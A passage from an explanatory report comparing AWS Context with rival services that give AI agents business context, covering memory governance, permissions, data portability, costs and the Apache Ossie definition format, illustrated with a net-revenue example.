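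### Turning a memory into a shared definition

Some memories matter to more people than the user who supplied them. If the Dublin manager tells the agent that accounts ending in `-qa` are test accounts, that fact affects everyone's revenue figures. A useful check is whether the statement would still be true if someone else asked the question. The rule about `-qa` accounts passes, but the preference for euros doesn't, even if ten managers share it.

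HKU SPACE's *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory* suggests merging repeated observations into one authoritative fact. Repetition is a good reason to investigate an observation, but it doesn't prove that the observation is right, just as a join's popularity in AWS Context doesn't prove that the join is right.

The company could use AgentCore's notifications to find candidates. A script would look for new records that mention a glossary term or a table and send them to the steward, without the user's name unless the steward needs it. The steward would check the `-qa` rule with the engineers who create test accounts before adding it to the graph.

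The steward should then have the personal copies deleted. Otherwise, if the engineers change the ending to `-test` next year, the steward can correct the graph once, but agents may still find the old rule in thirty people's memories.

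## Comparing AWS Context with rival context services

Once the steward has moved the `-qa` rule from thirty people's memories into a shared graph, the company depends on the supplier that runs it. TechTarget lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, Databricks, Snowflake, MongoDB and Tableau among the competitors to AWS that introduced tools in 2026 for giving agents business context. *AWS enters the context layer race with a graph that learns* quotes Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, who thinks every company with an agent platform needs such a tool.

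### Inferred, written and compiled context

The services differ mainly in how they establish that net revenue means orders minus returns, and when they do it.

AWS Context infers much of its graph from existing data. A company with 400 tables gets a rough draft of the graph early on, but stewards have to reject the false links and add the unwritten rules.

Snowflake's approach relies more on definitions that people write. An analyst creates a semantic view, which lists the tables, the joins and the formula for each metric. Databricks has metric views for this purpose, Microsoft has Power BI semantic models, and Google's Looker has the LookML modeling language. The software then writes the SQL, as dbt Labs' semantic layer does. This prevents double counting if the analyst's formula is right.

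Written definitions cover only the metrics somebody thought to define. Snowflake's Semantic View Autopilot drafts semantic views, but analysts still have to add any unwritten rules.

Pinecone, a company known for its vector database, has a service called Nexus that does more processing before an agent sends a query. It compiles company data into material for particular tasks. For the finance agent, such a service might write a short brief every night with the quarter's revenue, returns and main changes.

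How many tokens the brief saves depends on how often agents use it. If an agent reads 20,000 tokens of source material per question without the brief and 2,000 with it, each question saves 18,000 tokens. If writing the brief takes 180,000 tokens a day, it reduces total token use only when agents get more than ten questions a day. An agent that gets three questions a day would use fewer tokens without it.

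If a return arrives after the software writes a brief, the brief won't include it. In *Graph embeddings expose fraud rings and give AI agents context* (Anthony, 2026), IBM's Bruno Aziza compares acting on old data to crossing a street using information from five minutes ago. The comparison overstates the risk for a quarterly report, but it is about right for an agent that approves refunds.

Access to compiled text is also harder to control. Row filters don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to saved reports, so the software would need a separate brief for each level of access. Five regional managers and the finance director could need six briefs, which would raise the break-even point to 60 questions a day.

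Most products mix these methods. Stewards can write definitions in AWS Context, and a company could store compiled summaries beside a semantic view. During a trial, it helps to ask which part produced a correct answer, because a demonstration of an inferred graph may depend on a definition that the supplier's engineers wrote beforehand.

### The services side by side

Each large supplier sells several overlapping products. The table covers those closest to the net-revenue question.

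| Service | Where data must lie | Who writes definitions | Are links inferred? | How agents connect | How permissions apply | Price basis | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Context | Supported AWS services; outside catalogs in preview | Stewards | Yes, with steward review | Search API or MCP | The user's AWS permissions | Free graph for supported AWS data; queries cost extra | Generally available |
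| Snowflake semantic views | Snowflake, or outside tables it can read | Analysts, with software drafts | Drafting tool can propose them | Snowflake's agents or MCP | Snowflake roles and row rules | Snowflake usage credits | Generally available; Horizon Context and Cortex Sense announced June 2026 |
| Databricks metric views | Databricks tables, or databases it can query | Analysts | Analysts specify joins | SQL, or Databricks' Genie assistant | Unity Catalog permissions | Databricks computing | Public since 2025; confirm status of newer features |
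| Microsoft Fabric data agent with Power BI models | Microsoft's OneLake, or sources that Power BI can query | Model authors | Power BI can detect some; authors check | Data agent; MCP in preview in September | Fabric permissions and the model's row rules | Fabric capacity | Data agent generally available |
| Google Looker | BigQuery or another supported SQL database | LookML developers | Developers specify joins | API or MCP tools | Looker's access rules and the database login | Subscription plus database queries | Generally available |
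| Pinecone Nexus | Confirm which sources it can compile | Confirm how staff can correct the output | Confirm how it combines sources | Confirm supported agents | Test with two users | Ask for a quote that includes recompiling | Confirm with Pinecone |
| Neo4j | Neo4j, or in place through virtual graphs | The customer's graph designers | Automatic for documents; designers set other links | Graph queries or MCP | Neo4j roles in paid editions | Database size for the hosted service | Database available; confirm status of virtual graphs |

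The prices are hard to compare because the units differ. Fabric charges for capacity for as long as it runs, however few questions employees ask, while Snowflake charges for usage. A company can compare them by running the same 100 questions on each service and dividing the total cost, including staff time, by the number of correct answers.

Microsoft's large base of Power BI users is an advantage that the table doesn't cover. *Microsoft & Snowflake’s Commitment to Apache Ossie* (wadecb, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, reports that Power BI semantic models have more than 38 million monthly users. Many finance departments have therefore already written their revenue formula in Power BI. Copying that formula into AWS Context would give them two versions to maintain.

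Neo4j's strongest case is for fraud detection rather than revenue reports. A graph database is good at following long chains of connections, such as pharmacies that share owners, addresses and suspicious orders. Sudhir Hasbe, Neo4j's president and chief product officer, told Anthony that the drug company Gilead used one to look for people who divert free medicine meant for low-income patients. Gilead's data scientists found one case, turned its pattern of connections into a list of numbers (a graph embedding), and searched for pharmacies with similar patterns. Hasbe said they found 15% to 20% more fraud and cut false detections by almost half. The method suits the problem, but these figures come from the supplier rather than the customer and don't include the number of cases.

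Hasbe's further claim that context layers are "all powered by graphs" is too broad. Calculating net revenue takes two tables and one join, which an ordinary semantic view or a page of text can describe. Neo4j's virtual graphs are more relevant to a company that wants to connect many systems, because they leave the data in those systems.

Neo4j also supplies the graph in Intelligraph, a new IBM product. IBM sells Intelligraph to users of watsonx, its AI and data platform, and is their first contact for support. Those buyers would rely on both companies to fix a problem, which makes Neo4j somewhat less independent for them.

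### Leaving data and permissions in place

AWS's main argument against all these rivals is that customers who already use S3, Glue and Lake Formation can add AWS Context without moving their data, and that agents keep the permissions administrators have already set. *AWS enters the context layer race with a graph that learns* describes the appeal as avoiding integration work as well as dealing with fewer suppliers.

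The argument is sound for the invented company, which has its orders in Aurora and its history in S3. Moving the orders to Snowflake just to use semantic views would add a pipeline and a second set of access rules. But Snowflake, Databricks and Microsoft can make the same argument to their own customers, because it favors whichever supplier already holds the data.

If the company kept most of its data in Snowflake, AWS Context could add the Snowflake catalog to the graph through a feature that is in preview. Restricting the West manager's access would be the difficult part. Snowflake may have a rule that shows this manager only West orders, but the manager's AWS permissions don't include it. If the agent connected to Snowflake through one account shared by all users, the manager could get the full $1.0 million. To prevent this, the agent would have to connect as the manager, or engineers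 would have to recreate the rule in AWS. It would be simpler to keep the definition in a Snowflake semantic view and let the AWS agent call Snowflake through MCP.

Databricks is a less obvious case because its customers on AWS often keep their tables in their own S3 buckets, so no data has to move. But the row-level access rules may be in Databricks' Unity Catalog, which applies them when someone queries a table through Databricks. An agent with permission to read the S3 files directly could bypass those rules. Before connecting the graph, administrators should check that business agents can't open the underlying files.

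AWS's argument is weakest for data in business applications. A sales system may let each of 300 salespeople see only their own customers, based on territories that managers change every week. If the company copies the records into S3 for AWS Context to map, it has moved the data, and the application's access rules don't automatically come with it. An engineer would have to rebuild them in Lake Formation and keep them up to date. An agent that queries the sales system directly, with the salesperson's own login, avoids this.

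Shimmin wrote in August that AWS Context would need ready-made connections to such applications and to outside data platforms to serve as a universal layer. The Snowflake and Databricks previews begin to provide the data platform connections. To check the application connections, a company should ask for a demonstration with its own sales system, including a test with two salespeople who have different customers.

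### What a company can take with it

AWS publishes the graph's main metadata in Iceberg tables, which other companies' software can read. Shimmin argues that this leaves customers with full ownership of the graph and removes the usual objection to keeping business logic in a supplier's product. Caylent is more cautious, saying that customers can move the metadata but the graph won't behave the same way elsewhere, because AWS manages the inference that builds it, the search that agents use and the learning that changes the rankings.

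Caylent's account is more accurate. The exported tables might contain a row linking returns to orders through `order_id` and another linking net revenue to finance's definition. Rewriting that text from memory would take weeks, so the export is valuable. But it doesn't include the software that matches "How much did we make after returns?" to the term "net revenue", or that detects a new table and proposes a link.

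Both sources have commercial interests. Caylent sells consulting on AWS, so its warning about dependence is a little more persuasive because it doesn't help Caylent sell AWS projects. Futurum, Shimmin's employer, offers custom research, message testing and marketing help. Shimmin doesn't say in the note whether AWS pays for any of these, so it is fair to treat the note as a favorable opinion from a firm that works with technology suppliers, without assuming that AWS bought it.

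Iceberg also solves only part of the format problem. It specifies how to store the rows and columns of a table, but not what a link called "subtracts" means. If another supplier's software doesn't recognize that label, an engineer has to write a translation.

A company can test how much it depends on AWS Context by trying to work without it. Once a quarter, an engineer could export the metadata, give an agent outside AWS the relevant definitions as plain text, and ask it 20 questions with known answers. If that agent gets 17 right and the AWS version gets 18, leaving would be fairly easy. If it gets 8, the team can check which failures came from missing definitions and which came from losing AWS's search.

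Shimmin recommends that companies demand an open export from every supplier, which is good advice for customers of AWS's rivals too. LookML is designed for Looker, and Power BI's formulas use DAX, a Microsoft language. Neo4j's query language is close to GQL, an international standard published in 2024, and a company can run Neo4j's free edition on its own servers. That makes the database easier to keep if the company leaves the hosted service, though the free edition lacks some of the access controls.

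AWS Context may be only a small part of a company's dependence on AWS. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, reads the re:Invent announcements as an attempt to supply almost everything agents need, including a new Amazon model, rules, context, data access and spending controls. Any one of these may be replaceable, but a company that adopts all of them would have to rewrite its rules and budgets as well as its definitions, and test them together, to switch providers. Companies still have some choice of model, because agents built on other companies' models can use AWS Context through MCP.

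### A shared format for business definitions

A company could avoid some of this rewriting by keeping its definitions in a format that several products can read. The main attempt at such a format is the Open Semantic Interchange, which Snowflake, Salesforce, dbt Labs and others launched in September 2025. They released a first specification in January 2026. The project entered the Apache Software Foundation's incubator in June (Apache Software Foundation, *Apache Ossie (Incubating)*, 2026) and took the name Apache Ossie. The incubator is a trial period in which new projects adopt the foundation's way of working.

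An Ossie file is plain text that describes tables, the relationships between them and the formulas for metrics. The sample on the Apache Ossie website defines total revenue as the sum of the amount column, which would give the invented company $1.2 million. A file for its net revenue might look like this, if engineers first prepared a table with one row per order and the total refund beside it:

```yaml
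semantic_model:
  - name: finance
    datasets:
      - name: orders
        source: finance.public.orders_with_refunds
        primary_key: [order_id]
    metrics:
      - name: net_revenue
        expression:
          dialects:
            - dialect: ANSI_SQL
              expression: >
                SUM(CASE WHEN orders.is_test = false
                    THEN orders.amount - orders.refund
                    ELSE 0 END)
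```

The format lets finance correct a formula in one file and convert that file for each product, but it can transfer a wrong formula as easily as a right one. Five products need ten translators to exchange definitions through the format, one into it and one out of it for each product, compared with 20 if they exchange definitions directly.

Dremio, a data company that contributes to the project, describes Ossie as a specification with supporting tools, so a company still needs other software to run the queries. According to the project's proposal to the Apache Software Foundation, Snowflake, Salesforce, Dremio and dbt Labs already use it in production. All four also helped build it. More than 50 organizations have joined the wider group, but joining takes much less effort than supporting the format in a product.

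| Company | What it has done with Ossie |
|---|---|
| Snowflake | Helped found it, uses it in production and has a converter for its own models |
| Salesforce | Helped found it, uses it in production and contributed a translator for Tableau |
| dbt Labs | Helped found it, and its MetricFlow software can read Ossie files |
| Databricks | Joined the working group and contributed to the project |
| Microsoft | Committed to it in September 2026 and wrote a Power BI converter |
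| AWS | Joined, according to Shimmin; product support needs confirming |
| Google | Absent from Snowflake's early member list |

It is unclear whether AWS belongs to the coalition. *Prioritizing Intent Over Movement* (Shimmin, 2026) said in March that AWS had joined. But AWS isn't on the member list that Snowflake published with the first specification, and the later Apache proposal doesn't name it as a participant. AWS may have joined in between without contributing much. For a customer, membership matters less than whether the ontology import in AWS Context accepts an Ossie file, which can be checked with a short test file.

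The standard became more useful when Microsoft joined, because that connected Power BI's many existing models to Snowflake. The Information's *Microsoft Tears Down Its AI Data Wall* presents this as a large change. *Open Semantic Interchange (OSI) Reloaded* (2026), from the Power BI consultancy Prologika, is more restrained. It reports that only tables and relationships carry over from Microsoft's models to Ossie, and that the converter is open-source code, not a supported product feature.

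That limit could bring back the original mistake. If the conversion kept the orders and returns tables but dropped the net-revenue formula, an agent could find both tables and still report $1.2 million. A team should therefore convert the file, ask for net revenue in both products and compare the answers with finance's figure.

More complicated formulas will need more work on the standard. Snowflake's *Apache Ossie (Incubating)* (2026) lists complex relationships and windowing functions among the planned improvements. A windowing function calculates a figure across neighboring rows, such as average revenue over the previous four weeks. The project also doesn't yet have a standard way to send a query to every product that reads the format.

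Ossie's independence is also still developing. When the project applied to Apache, its core developers came from Snowflake, Dremio and dbt Labs, and the proposal lists this concentration as a risk. Apache's rules let contributors from other companies earn a vote, so Microsoft's involvement may help. For now, a company can store its definitions in Ossie and use a separate text file for any formulas that Ossie can't express.

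### A company mostly on AWS

The invented company should try AWS Context first because its data and permissions are already on AWS. The company can connect its 12 most-used tables and compare the results with those from a good text file, as in the earlier test, before paying anyone to review the other 388.

The steward should keep the master copy of each definition in Git, in Ossie or plain text, and load it into AWS from there. This takes a little longer than typing definitions into a web console. But if AWS raises the price of searches or a rival service is better next year, the company can switch using its own files instead of an export.

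Mueller's main concern about all context services is performance, especially with transactional data. The trial should therefore include some questions about live orders and measure how long the graph search takes. If finance's most important formulas are already in Power BI, they can stay there even if the data is on AWS, so the company should also test the Fabric data agent on the same questions.

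### A company spread over several clouds

A hypothetical retailer has orders in Snowflake, shipping records in AWS and advertising data in Google's BigQuery. Its agents answer 1,000 questions a month, and 700 of those questions need data from only one of the three systems.

For those 700 questions, each system can use its own context service and permissions, with shared definitions in Ossie files where the converters work. A single layer across all three clouds would add another supplier without making the questions much easier to answer.

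Of the other 300 questions, 240 combine orders with shipping dates. If day-old dates are good enough, the retailer can copy the shipping table into Snowflake every night and add it to the semantic view. Answering the remaining 60 questions costs $2,400 a month if an analyst paid $80 an hour spends half an hour on each. A service that connects all three systems is worth buying if it answers those questions correctly for less than that, including maintenance time.

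Candidates include Neo4j's virtual graphs and Starburst, whose software queries data across different systems. *Starburst adds context support to give AI agents consistent access* (Gillin, 2026) reported in November that Starburst had added support for business definitions. Looker can also connect to all three systems, but its ordinary joins work within one database connection, so it would suit the 700 questions better than the 60.

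The retailer could also let one agent query another. Prologika describes how a Snowflake agent could pass a question to a Fabric data agent through MCP, which keeps the definition and the query inside Fabric. This setup has no ready-made Snowflake connector, so engineers would have to build and maintain the link. It works well for a single figure such as advertising spend, but badly if the agents have to exchange millions of rows to match customers.

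Shimmin expects AWS's rivals to emphasize that they work across clouds. Buyers should test that claim with the user who has the least access, because a product may connect to three clouds but use a single account with broad access for each.

### A small team with ten tables

A team with ten well-described tables probably doesn't need a context service. At 15 columns per table and 40 words per column, the descriptions come to 6,000 words, or roughly 8,000 tokens, which the agent can read with every question. At a hypothetical $2 per million tokens, that costs 1.6 cents a question, or $16 a month for 1,000 questions. Much of the text will be obvious from the column names, so a shorter file may work just as well.

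The team can keep the file in Git and review each change like code. If several people need the same metrics in different dashboards, Ossie is a reasonable format, and software can check that the file follows the specification. Otherwise, ordinary sentences are easier to write and correct.

A text file doesn't limit access to data, so the database must still control which rows each person can see. Confidential definitions also need a separate file, because any user could ask the agent to repeat what it has read.

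The team should reconsider when the agent starts missing rules that are in the file, or when different people need to see different definitions. A merger that brings in a second sales system and another meaning of net revenue could cause both problems within a month, while growth to 30 tables might cause neither.
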